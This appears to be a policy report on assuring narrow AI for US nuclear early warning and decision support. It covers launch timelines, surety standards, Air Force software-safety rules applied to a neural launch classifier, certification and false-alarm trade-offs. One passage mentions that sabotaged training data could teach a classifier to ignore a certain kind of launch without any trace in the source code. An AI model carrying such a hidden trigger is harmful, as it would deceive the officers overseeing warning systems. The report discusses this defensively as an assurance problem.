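# Assuring narrow AI for nuclear warning and decision support: testing, verification and human oversight

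## How nuclear warning and launch decisions work, and where narrow AI fits

Nuclear-armed states watch for missile attacks with satellites and radars, and they keep command posts and communication links ready to carry orders to their forces. People run these networks, but computers do much of the work, including filtering sensor data, matching readings from different places and drawing the displays that officers look at. Governments are considering artificial intelligence (AI) for some of these jobs, and the United States already uses simple forms of it. Most of the candidates are narrow AI, meaning systems trained for one bounded task, such as distinguishing a missile launch from a fire or a reflection in infrared data.

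A fault in such a component could help start a nuclear war by mistake or keep a government from detecting a real attack. So before one is installed, people have to show that it is reliable enough and work out how much control the officers and the head of state still have once software has influenced the information they see. Both problems change depending on where in the process the component is used.

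### From launch to order

The American process is the best documented. Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group, drew up a minute-by-minute timeline of what would follow if Russia launched an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States. About one minute after launch, a US infrared satellite detects the hot plume from the missile's engine, which burns for four to seven minutes. The satellite data go straight to warning teams at NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that warns of air and missile attack; at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces; and at the Pentagon's command center.

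The raw data are hot spots, many of which have nothing to do with missiles. Software has to discard fires and sunlight glinting off clouds, then join successive readings of one object into a track with a speed and direction. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that early-warning systems do this with programmed rules and then pass the result to human operators, who check it.

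When the engine burns out, the plume disappears and ground radars take over the tracking. Radar is also an independent check because it works on different physics. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false detection by an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. US officers call this use of two different kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". Radar detection comes later, however, because the missile must first climb above the horizon. After a North Korean launch, two radar sites in Alaska would pick up the missile within a few minutes, according to an estimate in the NZ Herald by Bruce Blair, a nuclear security researcher and former missile launch officer. The delay was longer for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first US early-warning radars gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. On a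 thirty-minute flight, radar would therefore detect the missile roughly halfway through.

The warning crews now have to judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it will land. If they think it may be real, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. These advisers give the president details and an assessment of the possible attack (Congressional Research Service, 2020), but only the president has the authority to order a launch.

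The president gives the order through the "football", a suitcase of communications equipment that a military aide keeps close by. According to a Congressional Research Service brief (2024), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order, confirming that it comes from the president. The chairman is part of the chain of communication but not the chain of command. A command center then sends a coded message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who carry out the order if the message's codes match the ones they hold. Once a missile is launched, nobody can call it back, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

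### Launch under attack and the thirty-minute clock

The time pressure comes from the option to launch under attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) defines this as firing US land-based missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before they destroy their targets, about thirty minutes later. Many writers call this launch on warning. The option exists because missile silos are in fixed, known places that an attacker can target. Submarines hidden at sea can survive an attack and fire afterwards, so their commanders have no such deadline.

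Public sources allow a rough breakdown of those thirty minutes. Blair wrote in The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most ten minutes to decide. A 1975 report by the RAND research organization, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting both leaves thirteen minutes to detect the launch, confirm it, assess it and get everyone on the call. If radar confirmation comes only at the fifteen-minute mark, it takes about two of the president's ten minutes. These figures come from different decades and authors, so the sums are only approximate, but they show that there may not be time for both full confirmation and ten minutes of thought.

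A submarine can fire from much nearer, and common public estimates put the flight time from waters off the US coast at ten to fifteen minutes. Satellites still need about a minute to detect the plume, and the silo missiles need about seven minutes to get away, which leaves between two and seven minutes for all the human steps. US officials had seen by the early 1960s that they could launch on warning of a Soviet ICBM attack, according to the National Security Archive. Submarines later added to the case for doing so. A declassified 1968 history from Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force of the time, recommended launching on warning as the best military answer to submarine-launched strikes on the silos. Satellites made the option more practical in the early 1970s, and the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote it into official war plans.

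A separate Congressional Research Service brief (2024) lays out the old dispute over whether the United States should keep the option. Critics argue that a president who acted on a false warning within thirty minutes would start a global nuclear war, and that a president who could not launch so fast would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that having the option does not oblige the president to use it, because the president can always delay. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, makes the same point but adds that holding back may in some circumstances leave the country worse off. The president can indeed wait, but waiting past the deadline for the silo missiles means accepting that the attack may destroy them, so the quality of the warning in the first fifteen minutes matters a great deal.

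The posture also explains why officers find AI attractive. Software that saved two minutes in assessment would give the president noticeably longer to think. But the same time pressure also limits how long anyone has to check the software's output.

### Functions and means

US writers use two similar abbreviations for this machinery and often confuse them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, keeps them apart. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI office. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear operations, and US doctrine divides it into five functions:

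- Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events. Missile warning belongs here.
- Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that come before any use of nuclear weapons.
- Force direction means carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop.
- Planning means writing and revising the plans from which a president would choose.
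- Force management is the daily work of assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that carry out these functions. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite estimates of more than 200 separate systems, and Shanahan counts over 100 in the Air Force alone. Most of these systems also serve conventional forces. A program office can therefore buy an AI tool for an ordinary military purpose and later find that its output reaches people who advise on nuclear use.

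Nuclear-armed states organize their warning and launch decisions in different ways. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia resembles the United States, with a sprawling Cold War system under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with less old hardware, so it can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan put collective bodies in charge, each under a prime minister, and keep their command posts close to the political capital, which raises the worry that a single strike or failure could disable the whole structure. Britain and France rely mainly on submarines at sea, so they have less reason to hurry.

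Outsiders can inspect very little of this. The Arms Control Association reported that the Chinese government acknowledged in a November 2025 white paper that it was improving its strategic early warning and its command and control, but experts outside China have little public information about AI's role in that work. Most of the evidence on this subject is American, mainly because American officials testify and publish.

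### A launch classifier and the vocabulary of assurance

One component of a warning system could be a classifier that receives a few seconds of infrared data from a satellite and labels each hot spot "launch" or "not a launch". An older program would do this with rules that an engineer wrote, for example that a source counts as a launch if it brightens at a certain rate and then moves upward. Another engineer can read such a rule and dispute it. A neural network has no such rule. Its developers show it thousands of labeled examples and adjust millions of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Then they normally freeze the numbers and install the result.

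Mishra and Reiner observe that planners of nuclear systems have preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They link this preference to determinism, the property that the same input always gives the same output. A frozen neural network can also be deterministic, but it lacks transparency because nobody can tell from its weights how it will respond to a new input.

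Five terms describe what engineers and officials do about this.

A *specification* is a written statement of what the component must do. A hypothetical specification for the classifier might require it to flag 99.9 percent of launches of the listed missile types within twenty seconds, with no more than one false alarm a year.

*Verification* is checking that the component meets its specification. For the classifier, a test team would run it on recorded data with known answers and count the errors. (Arms control experts use the same word for another activity, checking a state's compliance with an agreement.)

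*Validation* means checking that the specification and the component fit the real task. A classifier can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, the list of missile types may leave out a new one with a dimmer plume, the recorded data may come from an older satellite, or the classifier may give only a yes or no when the warning crew needs to know how uncertain the result is.

In *certification*, a responsible authority formally accepts that the system meets the rules for use. This adds no knowledge about the system, and the certification's value depends on the rules and the evidence behind it.

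All this work should produce *assurance*, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that the classifier will behave acceptably in its intended use. An officer's confidence may be unjustified even after watching the classifier give right answers for two years. If no real attack occurred in that time, the officer has learned almost nothing about how the classifier handles one.

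General-purpose language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are much harder to fit into this scheme. A tester can define and count the classifier's errors because it accepts one kind of data and gives one of two answers. A language model can accept and produce any text, and no short specification covers what a good answer would be to every question a staff officer might ask in a crisis. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since, but their range of possible outputs is no smaller and the specification is still missing. Shanahan also points out that an analyst may use a language model for an unrelated assessment, which then feeds into nuclear planning without any mention of the model. He wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever someone has used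 generative AI (AI that produces text or images) in work that supports nuclear options.

### Candidate uses along the chain

The earliest step at which narrow AI could be used is interpreting sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives several examples. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors matters because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

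Data fusion merges data from many sensors into one picture. NORAD's Pathfinder tool combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to sit in separate systems, and Mishra and Reiner report that operators can assess threats faster with it. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would join satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Fusion provides more evidence for each decision, but it also relies on one piece of software to combine readings that officers used to compare themselves. If that software is wrong, the satellite and radar data may appear to agree when they do not.

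In attack assessment, the software would help determine what an attack consists of. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help distinguish real warheads from decoys, assess damage and confirm threats faster. One difficulty, as Agahi points out, is that a system may detect a launch very well and still lack the political and military context needed to tell an attack from a test.

Option generation is the use of AI closest to the president. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded STRATCOM, said in November 2024 that if a president asked for something new, he would rather answer that options would follow in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports those remarks along with a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers. One panelist, Major General Ty Neuman, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most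 secure path for a message from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not work out which of a hundred possible paths was safe. He also insisted on a human in the loop, because bad data could corrupt the machine's output. These two positions are hard to reconcile, since an operator who cannot find the safe path unaided is poorly placed to notice that the machine has picked the wrong one.

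Maintenance is outside the chain of warning and launch decisions. Software can use records of past failures to predict which part of a radar or communications link will break next. If a prediction is wrong, technicians usually have time to discover the error.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a February 2025 expert workshop. The experts were less worried about AI outputs that people can check without time pressure than about outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can check in time. By this criterion, using AI for maintenance is less worrying than using it to generate options in a crisis.

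Early warning is harder to classify. The workshop's participants listed it among the low-stakes uses, with older rule-based software in mind. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* puts it among the uses with significantly higher stakes, and participants in a roundtable a year later warned that using AI to combine early-warning data could raise the risk of accidental error. The higher-stakes view is stronger by the workshop's own test, because a launch classifier works under extreme time pressure and officers cannot see for themselves whether it is right.

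Workshop participants also questioned whether AI is the way to gain more time for decisions. Some feared that faster analysis would simply lead people to decide faster. Governments can lengthen decision time by other means, including changes of doctrine, but the United States had no agreed method for comparing an AI proposal with such alternatives.

### What is in use now

Published accounts of the current use of AI appear to contradict each other. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, though he thought indirect integration through neighboring systems was almost certain. According to the policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation's summary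 of the later roundtable, reports that participants assumed AI was already part of some NC3 components.

Much of the conflict comes from differing definitions of "narrow AI". Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs, and by that definition narrow AI has been in the warning chain for decades. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper for the 2026 roundtable, reserves the term for machine-learning systems that do well-defined tasks. There is much less public evidence that systems of this kind are used in the warning chain. According to the 2025 workshop summary, the United States uses "classic", rule-based AI to fuse warning data from several command centers, and is only "likely exploring" machine learning and deep learning. Pathfinder is the closest thing to a fielded example of machine learning, but NORAD also tracks aircraft, and the published description does not specify how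 much Pathfinder contributes to missile warning.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This statement of intent is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's sentence unless "directly" means something close to the launch decision itself. It also implies that most of the adoption had yet to happen. Saltini and colleagues go further and call it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. They cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear laboratories and agencies on research and risk evaluation. These agreements show official interest but are weak evidence about which systems warning centers use.

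Official statements have become steadily more favorable to AI. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, did not mention it. In a 2024 speech that STRATCOM published, Cotton said the command was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernizing NC3, and his 2025 statement to Congress was the first from the command with a section on NC3 and AI. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke at the command's annual symposium in August 2026. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll described the Pentagon as modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, among other efforts. Listing the two together does not amount to announcing AI inside NC3.

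The accounts agree that the AI now in the US system is narrow or even simpler, and that it was first used in early warning. They also agree that human operators still interpret what the warning systems produce, as Agahi confirmed in November 2026. The officials all promise that a human will make the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the accounts identifies a trained neural network that issues missile warnings today, but given the secrecy, one may still exist.

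The strongest recent language on AI comes from missile defense, which is outside NC3 but close to it. In a 2026 notice on space-based interceptors, Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, wrote that missile defenses, space-based tracking and advanced interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to cope with faster and more maneuverable threats. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that senior military leaders want AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield. Missile defense and nuclear warning need the same information about the same launches. If they share sensors and tracks, software approved for aiming interceptors could inform the emergency conference with the president without anyone having tested it for that purpose.

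## What existing nuclear safety rules demand of software

The main US standards for nuclear weapon safety date from 1960, and the Air Force publishes a sixty-page rulebook for the software in its nuclear weapon systems. They are the natural starting point for judging an AI component. The rules are strict, and a neural network would fail some of them. But they apply to the equipment that carries out an order, while much of the AI that officers want would be used before the order, for warning and advice.

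### The four standards and the numerical limits

Nuclear surety is the US term for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon has four surety standards. Each calls for "positive measures", meaning design features, procedures or other controls, that do one of the following:

- prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield in an accident or after a crew jettisons it;
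- prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority (prearming is the first, reversible step in readying a weapon);
- prevent those same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions or in a credible accident;
- keep the weapons adequately secure.

This list follows the Department of the Air Force's software rulebook, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), also known as Manual 91-119. The version amended in August 2022 appears to be the newest public edition. The Pentagon has since revised the standards themselves, and *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* (2024) calls this the first substantive change since 1960. The new Department of Defense instruction also incorporates existing requirements on cybersecurity, supply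 chains and threats from emerging technology.

None of the four standards contains a probability. The numbers come from the Energy Department, whose laboratories design the warheads. They appear in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), or Order 452.1G, which officials approved on August 5, 2026, to replace a version from 2023. It sets three limits on a new or refurbished weapon:

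- In normal environments, which are the conditions that designers expect in storage, transport and service, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, such as a plane crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the weapon's chemical explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

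The first two limits apply until the weapon receives its "enabling input stimuli", the special signals and physical conditions that unlock its safety devices. All three limit the chance that the weapon explodes without an order. A warhead could meet all three and still destroy a city because a president believed a false alarm, so "one in a billion" cannot serve as a ready-made standard for warning software.

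The Air Force sets further limits for the missiles and aircraft that carry the warheads. Its companion manual on hardware (Department of the Air Force, 2023) requires the probability of an inadvertent programmed launch to stay below one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime. The limit for accidental ignition of a missile's engine is one in ten million. These limits, too, cover only faults in the weapon system. A crew's launch on a valid order does not count as inadvertent, even if the warning behind the order was wrong.

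### How engineers justify one in a million

The limits go back to a letter of March 1968 from Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military with the nuclear laboratories. Two bombers carrying nuclear weapons had recently crashed and scattered radioactive material, one near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and the other near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes an earlier accident, in 1964, involving a bomber with five weapons aboard on an icy runway in Indiana. The bombs went through extreme cold and then an intense fire, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Engineers concluded that they could not list every environment in advance, so they needed a general method of building in safety.

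Nuclear weapon designers could not rely on repeated trials to verify that a weapon meets its safety limits. Wolfgang, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, calls a failure probability of one in a million almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use up far more parts than the weapons program would ever make. Even one in a thousand is hard to verify. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, a Sandia briefing, estimates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 percent confidence in that figure, for one safety subsystem in one set of conditions. Brewer writes that Sandia "asserts" that a weapon meets the limits, based on physics, robust design, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment.

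The argument divides the problem among three safety subsystems, each with a failure probability of no more than one in a thousand. In normal conditions all three would have to fail before the weapon could detonate, so the combined probability is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

In an accident the engineers take credit only for the two subsystems that they designed for accidents, which gives one in a million.

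Multiplying the subsystems' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail for unrelated reasons. A common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats two of them, would leave the weapon's risk at one in a thousand or worse. Sandia's designers therefore give the subsystems different materials, operating principles, locations and sometimes design teams, and a separately funded group looks for hidden connections between them.

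The subsystems are mostly physical. The Department of Defense's handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* describes how they fit together. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon. A switch called a "stronglink" lets energy through the barrier only after it receives one complex pattern of pulses, unlike anything that lightning or static electricity would produce. A modern weapon has two stronglinks, one that requires a pattern entered by a person and one that requires the motion of a proper flight. Next to them is a "weaklink", a part that the weapon needs to detonate. In a fire, the weaklink fails before the stronglinks or the barrier.

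This reasoning is persuasive because engineers understand why each part stays safe. Brewer's test for a safety feature is that engineers can identify its critical parameters, analyze them, demonstrate them physically, reproduce them in manufacture and check them in the finished product. A weaklink's critical parameter might be a melting temperature. A launch classifier has millions of weights, and no engineer can identify the ones that keep it from mistaking sunlight for a missile. Adding a second classifier would not fix the argument, because two networks trained on the same recordings may fail on the same unfamiliar cloud. Engineers therefore can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both would fail.

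Satellites and radars give missile warning something like independent barriers, which is a reason to keep their readings separate until a person has compared them.

The Energy Department notes in its order that, even for warheads, nobody can give the absolute assurance that the word "prevent" implies. For work on nuclear explosives, it normally requires at least two independent measures against every credible accident scenario, and it prefers passive features, such as a wall, to active ones that must operate in time.

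### Critical signals and the three grades of checking

Software becomes part of a nuclear weapon's safety case when it can affect a critical signal. Department of the Air Force rules define a critical signal as an action or message that helps ready, launch or release a nuclear weapon, or make it safe. Examples are the code that authorizes a warhead's use, the command that ignites a missile's engine, the data that confirm the target's location, and the "safing command" that returns a weapon to a safe state.

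The program office for a weapon system has to trace every critical signal from the person who starts it to the device that acts on it. Its analysis must list each component along the way, what that component could do to the signal, and what protects the signal. Some components have no safety impact, such as a converter that changes an encrypted signal from one digital format to another but cannot interpret it. Software is "nuclear critical" if it can start or change a critical signal or block a safing command.

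The Air Force Safety Center then decides how much checking a component needs. There are three grades.

| Grade | Typical software | Who checks | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Updated software next to the nuclear code, when the nuclear code itself stays the same | The developer, or a body that the program office names | Side effects on critical signals |
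| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Software that passes on critical signals or supplies targeting or navigation data | An independent organization | Whether the software meets its safety requirements |
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | Software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that does | An independent organization with its own requirements and procedures | The same, plus unintended actions and deliberate sabotage |

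To count as independent, the checkers may not belong to the same company as the developers, and their management, funding and technical work must be separate. People who leave the checking team may not join the developers on the same program for three years or one software release cycle, whichever is longer. The checkers also keep their test methods secret from the developers, and their defect reports should not reveal which procedure found the defect. This secrecy would be even more valuable for a neural network than for ordinary software, because a developer who trained the network on the test cases would get excellent scores that did not predict how it would perform on new cases.

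The strictest grade, the Cross-Check Analysis, requires the team to verify that the system performs its authorized functions when it receives authorization "and nothing else". The team should finish by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the result bit for bit with what the developer delivered.

In one of the Air Force's examples, a weapon finds its position with two independent methods, such as inertial sensors and radar. The two sources may not need independent evaluation, because each checks the other, but the software that merges them into one position would most likely need a Cross-Check Analysis. If the manual applied to missile warning software, the same reasoning would put software that fuses satellite and radar warnings in the strictest grade.

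### A neural network against the rules

Suppose the Air Force did apply the manual to the launch classifier and treated its "launch" label as a critical signal. The developers have finished training and frozen the weights. The rules would cover those weights even if the developers argued that they are only data, not code, because the Air Force counts configuration files, external parameters and data files as software if they affect what a weapon system does.

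*Readable source code.* The checkers should evaluate software at the level of its source code, and all of that code should be intelligible and easy to audit, including any that another program generated. The program that runs the classifier would pass. It consists of a few routines that multiply and add numbers, and a programmer could write it in C, one of the three languages the Air Force accepts for new software. But those routines would be almost the same in a network that recognized cats. Everything specific to missiles is in the weights, which an auditor can print out but cannot interpret. The classifier therefore fails the purpose of this rule, even if it arguably satisfies the wording.

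A related rule bars unused code from nuclear software. The Air Force's preferred way to prove compliance is to run tests until every statement has executed. In an ordinary program, a statement that never runs may be a forgotten feature or a hidden trap. But a simple neural network executes nearly all of its statements on every input, so one test image could be enough to pass, without showing how the network would treat the next image.

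*Requirements traced to tests.* Developers must trace each surety requirement through the specifications and the design to the code, and then to the test that checks it. For ordinary software, the trace should reach the smallest unit, typically a single function. Developers of the classifier can match a requirement such as "do not report sunlit clouds as launches" to a set of test recordings, but they cannot trace it to a part of the network, because no identifiable part carries it out. When a test fails, there are no responsible lines to correct, so the developers can only add examples, retrain and test again.

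*Single-purpose components.* The lowest-level components that start or pass on a critical signal must do nothing else. A classifier with one input and two possible outputs meets this rule when viewed from outside, but a general-purpose language model does not. The Air Force also requires developers to divide software by function and limit how the parts interact. The classifier is not divided this way internally, because the same weights help to recognize missiles, fires and reflections.

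The rule against *self-modifying code* requires that software be unable to change its own instructions or those of another program. A network with frozen weights complies. It is less clear whether the wording covers a network that keeps learning in service, because it would change its weights but not its instructions. The next rule would exclude such a network anyway.

Only certified configurations may go into operation, and a bit-for-bit comparison is one accepted way to prove that the fielded version matches the certified one. The comparison is easy for a model with frozen weights, because the weights are a file like any other.

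Rebuilding the software independently is much harder. Checkers can recompile ordinary source code and expect the same program. To rebuild a network, they have to repeat the training, which normally starts from random numbers and can give different weights each time unless the developers control every source of variation. Without that control, checkers can confirm that they hold the right file but not that it came from the declared data. This matters most for sabotage, because someone who slipped false examples into the training data could teach the network to ignore a certain kind of launch, and a search of the source code would not reveal the sabotage.

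A frozen classifier could therefore fully meet the rules on self-modification and identical versions, and could meet the rule on single-purpose components at least when viewed from the outside. It could meet the tracing rule only in part, and it could not give auditors the readable logic that the source-code rule is meant to provide. These failures would not automatically bar it. The Air Force words the source-code rule as a "should" and the other four as "shall", and a program office that cannot comply with a requirement can apply for a deviation. But the office would be asking to replace code inspection with other evidence, and the manual contains no alternative method for a component that people can test but not read.

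Retraining would mean repeating the whole process. After a change to ordinary software, engineers can use the trace to see which sections changed and decide how much to retest. Retraining can alter every weight at once, so they would have no unchanged section to exclude from retesting. Regression testing alone would not be enough, because the Air Force allows that only when the nuclear code has not changed. A change to nuclear critical software goes back through certification, and when that calls for a Cross-Check Analysis, the team must also examine every component that connects to the software. For nuclear critical software, the Air Force also prohibits "continuous delivery", the commercial practice of sending out frequent updates after mostly automated tests. Even moving the same software to a different processor can trigger a new independent check.

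These restrictions are sensible for a launch switch, whose function hardly changes in thirty years, but they would be awkward for a warning classifier. If another country fielded a new missile that the certified network missed, the corrected network would have to wait for certification. Until then, a program manager would have to choose between a version with a known weakness and one that no independent reviewer has checked.

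### Where the rules stop

The Air Force's hardware rules prohibit a warning system from launching anything. A ground-based missile may launch only when people intentionally operate the authorization and launch control devices, and no other system may start a launch sequence. Until the crew receives the coded order, the weapon system must not contain enough information to launch.

The software rules begin at about the same place. A critical signal starts with "human intent", meaning an authorized person's action, and the program office traces the signal forward from there. The analysis does not cover what led the person to act.

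The clearest example is mission planning for aircraft. Once a target's coordinates are in the weapon system, the Department of the Air Force protects them as a critical signal. But the planning software that produced them needs no nuclear safety certification, because an operator "establishes human intent by entering targeting data into the nuclear weapon system". If the software produces a wrong coordinate and the operator copies it, the error enters the weapon system and counts as human intent.

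Missile warning appears to fall outside the manual for a similar reason. The Air Force does not exempt it by name, but it leaves warning messages off the list of critical signals, and everything on that list concerns the country's own weapons. The Air Force also refers readers to the list for what it means to "monitor the use of a nuclear weapon", a phrase in the manual's scope that could otherwise be stretched to cover warning software. A launch report goes to officers and then to the president, and the traced path starts only when someone acts on the president's order.

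The reason for the exemption is much weaker for warning software than for mission planning software. A planner with time can check a coordinate against a map, but a warning officer has only sensors and software to go by. Software that drafts options for the president is closer to mission planning software because staff could in principle check each option, but they would have only the few minutes described earlier to do it.

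This creates an odd incentive to send the launch classifier's output to a screen for an officer to read, because the manual then no longer applies. If engineers wired the classifier directly into nuclear critical software, it would face the strictest checking the Air Force has. Keeping a person between the classifier and that software is a good rule for other reasons, but it also removes the classifier from the best public system for checking it.

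Applying the manual unchanged to warning software would not work well either, because its rules depend on having a safe state. When weapon software detects a serious fault, it must stop all critical signals and return to that state. The Air Force treats a launch command that fails to get through as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem. This is right for a weapon in peacetime, because doing nothing is safe. A warning system has no such safe state. If it goes silent after a fault, it may miss an attack, and if it reports a launch as a precaution, it may help cause a war. Rules for warning software would have to limit both missed attacks and false alarms.

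Only the rules about people and procedure would transfer to AI. An independent organization could hold secret test data, confirm that the installed weights are the certified ones, and trace every component between the satellite and the president's advisers, as program offices now trace critical signals.

### Who certifies missile warning

Warning systems have their own certification process, although little of it is public. A Department of Defense manual on weapon safety refers readers to a separate directive, S-5210.81, for the safety and security of nuclear command and control, and the "S" marks that directive as secret. Missile warning plausibly comes under it, since Space Systems Command describes one of its warning ground systems as vital to nuclear command and control. The directive may contain software rules as strict as the Air Force's, but outsiders cannot check.

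The visible part of these rules is operational certification by the commands that use the data. The main network, Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment, carries sensor reports to the warning centers. InstantMarkets' *REQUEST FOR INFORMATION RFI for FA872323R0003 Missile Warning MWMissile Tracking MTEnhancement Integration* reproduces a government notice saying that the part of the network serving NORAD combines launch data from "certified sources". A new sensor therefore needs approval before its reports can be included.

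The Space Based Infrared System, a family of US warning satellites and sensors, shows how this has worked. During trials in 2008, operators fed live data from its first sensor in a highly elliptical orbit into operational networks for the first time. Air Force Space Command then accepted the sensor, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, but STRATCOM still had to certify that the sensor and its ground component were ready, which it did in December. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2008), described this as completing the system's development, activation and certification.

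STRATCOM certified a second sensor the following August. The certification allowed a space operator to send a launch report from that sensor through the warning network to military commanders (Wade, *USSTRATCOM accepts America's newest missile warning payload*). For a later satellite in the same family, testers also injected simulated "stressing scenarios" before officials cleared it for a formal evaluation and trial period (SatNews, *U.S.A.F. Space & Missile Systems Center… Almost Ready For Warfighters…*, 2012).

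This process examines whether the whole system of sensor, ground station and crew gives useful warnings in realistic service, which the weapon software rules do not. In assurance terms, it is closer to validation. A neural network would fit into it more easily than into Manual 91-119, because a trial of the whole system does not require anyone to read the code.

The announcements do not include the criteria for passing. The U.S. Space Force (2022) describes the information its warning units provide as "reliable, unambiguous, timely, continuous, and accurate", but gives no number for any of the five. The public accounts also do not specify whether independent checkers inspect the software, how many false alarms a sensor may produce, or whether a software update requires a new certification. The value of a certificate for a classifier that its developers retrain every year would depend on that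 last requirement.

Publicly available rules cover decision-support software even less. The certifications described here apply to sensors and their ground systems, not to programs that summarize intelligence, rank options or estimate an enemy's intentions for the president's advisers.

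## False alarms and the accuracy a warning system needs

Outsiders can estimate how accurate a warning system would have to be from the record of past errors and some arithmetic, even without published limits on false alarms. Attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate classifier would be false. A second source of data helps a great deal, but only if no single fault can cause false alarms in both.

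### The alarm threshold

A warning system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm when there is no attack, and a false negative is an attack that sets off no alarm. Engineers can trade one for the other by moving the threshold at which the alarm sounds.

Suppose the launch classifier gives every hot spot a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for spots that look more like a missile launch. Dim launches score as low as 0.7, while a few reflections off clouds score as high as 0.8. Because these scores overlap, no threshold can catch every launch without also raising some false alarms. A threshold of 0.6 catches every launch but also raises alarms over clouds, while a threshold of 0.9 stops the cloud alarms but misses the dim launches.

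Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, argues that nobody can lower the chance of a false alarm without raising the chance of a missed launch, or the reverse. This is true for a given sensor and program, but a sharper sensor or a better classifier can lower both by separating clouds from launches more reliably. That is the main technical argument for using machine learning in early warning.

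Nuclear forces want almost no false alarms, which could start a war by mistake, and almost no missed attacks. Countries balance the two errors differently. A state that relies on submarines at sea has good reason to accept a few more misses in return for fewer false alarms. A state that fears losing most of its weapons in a surprise attack may prefer the opposite. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push states to adopt AI more quickly and widely.

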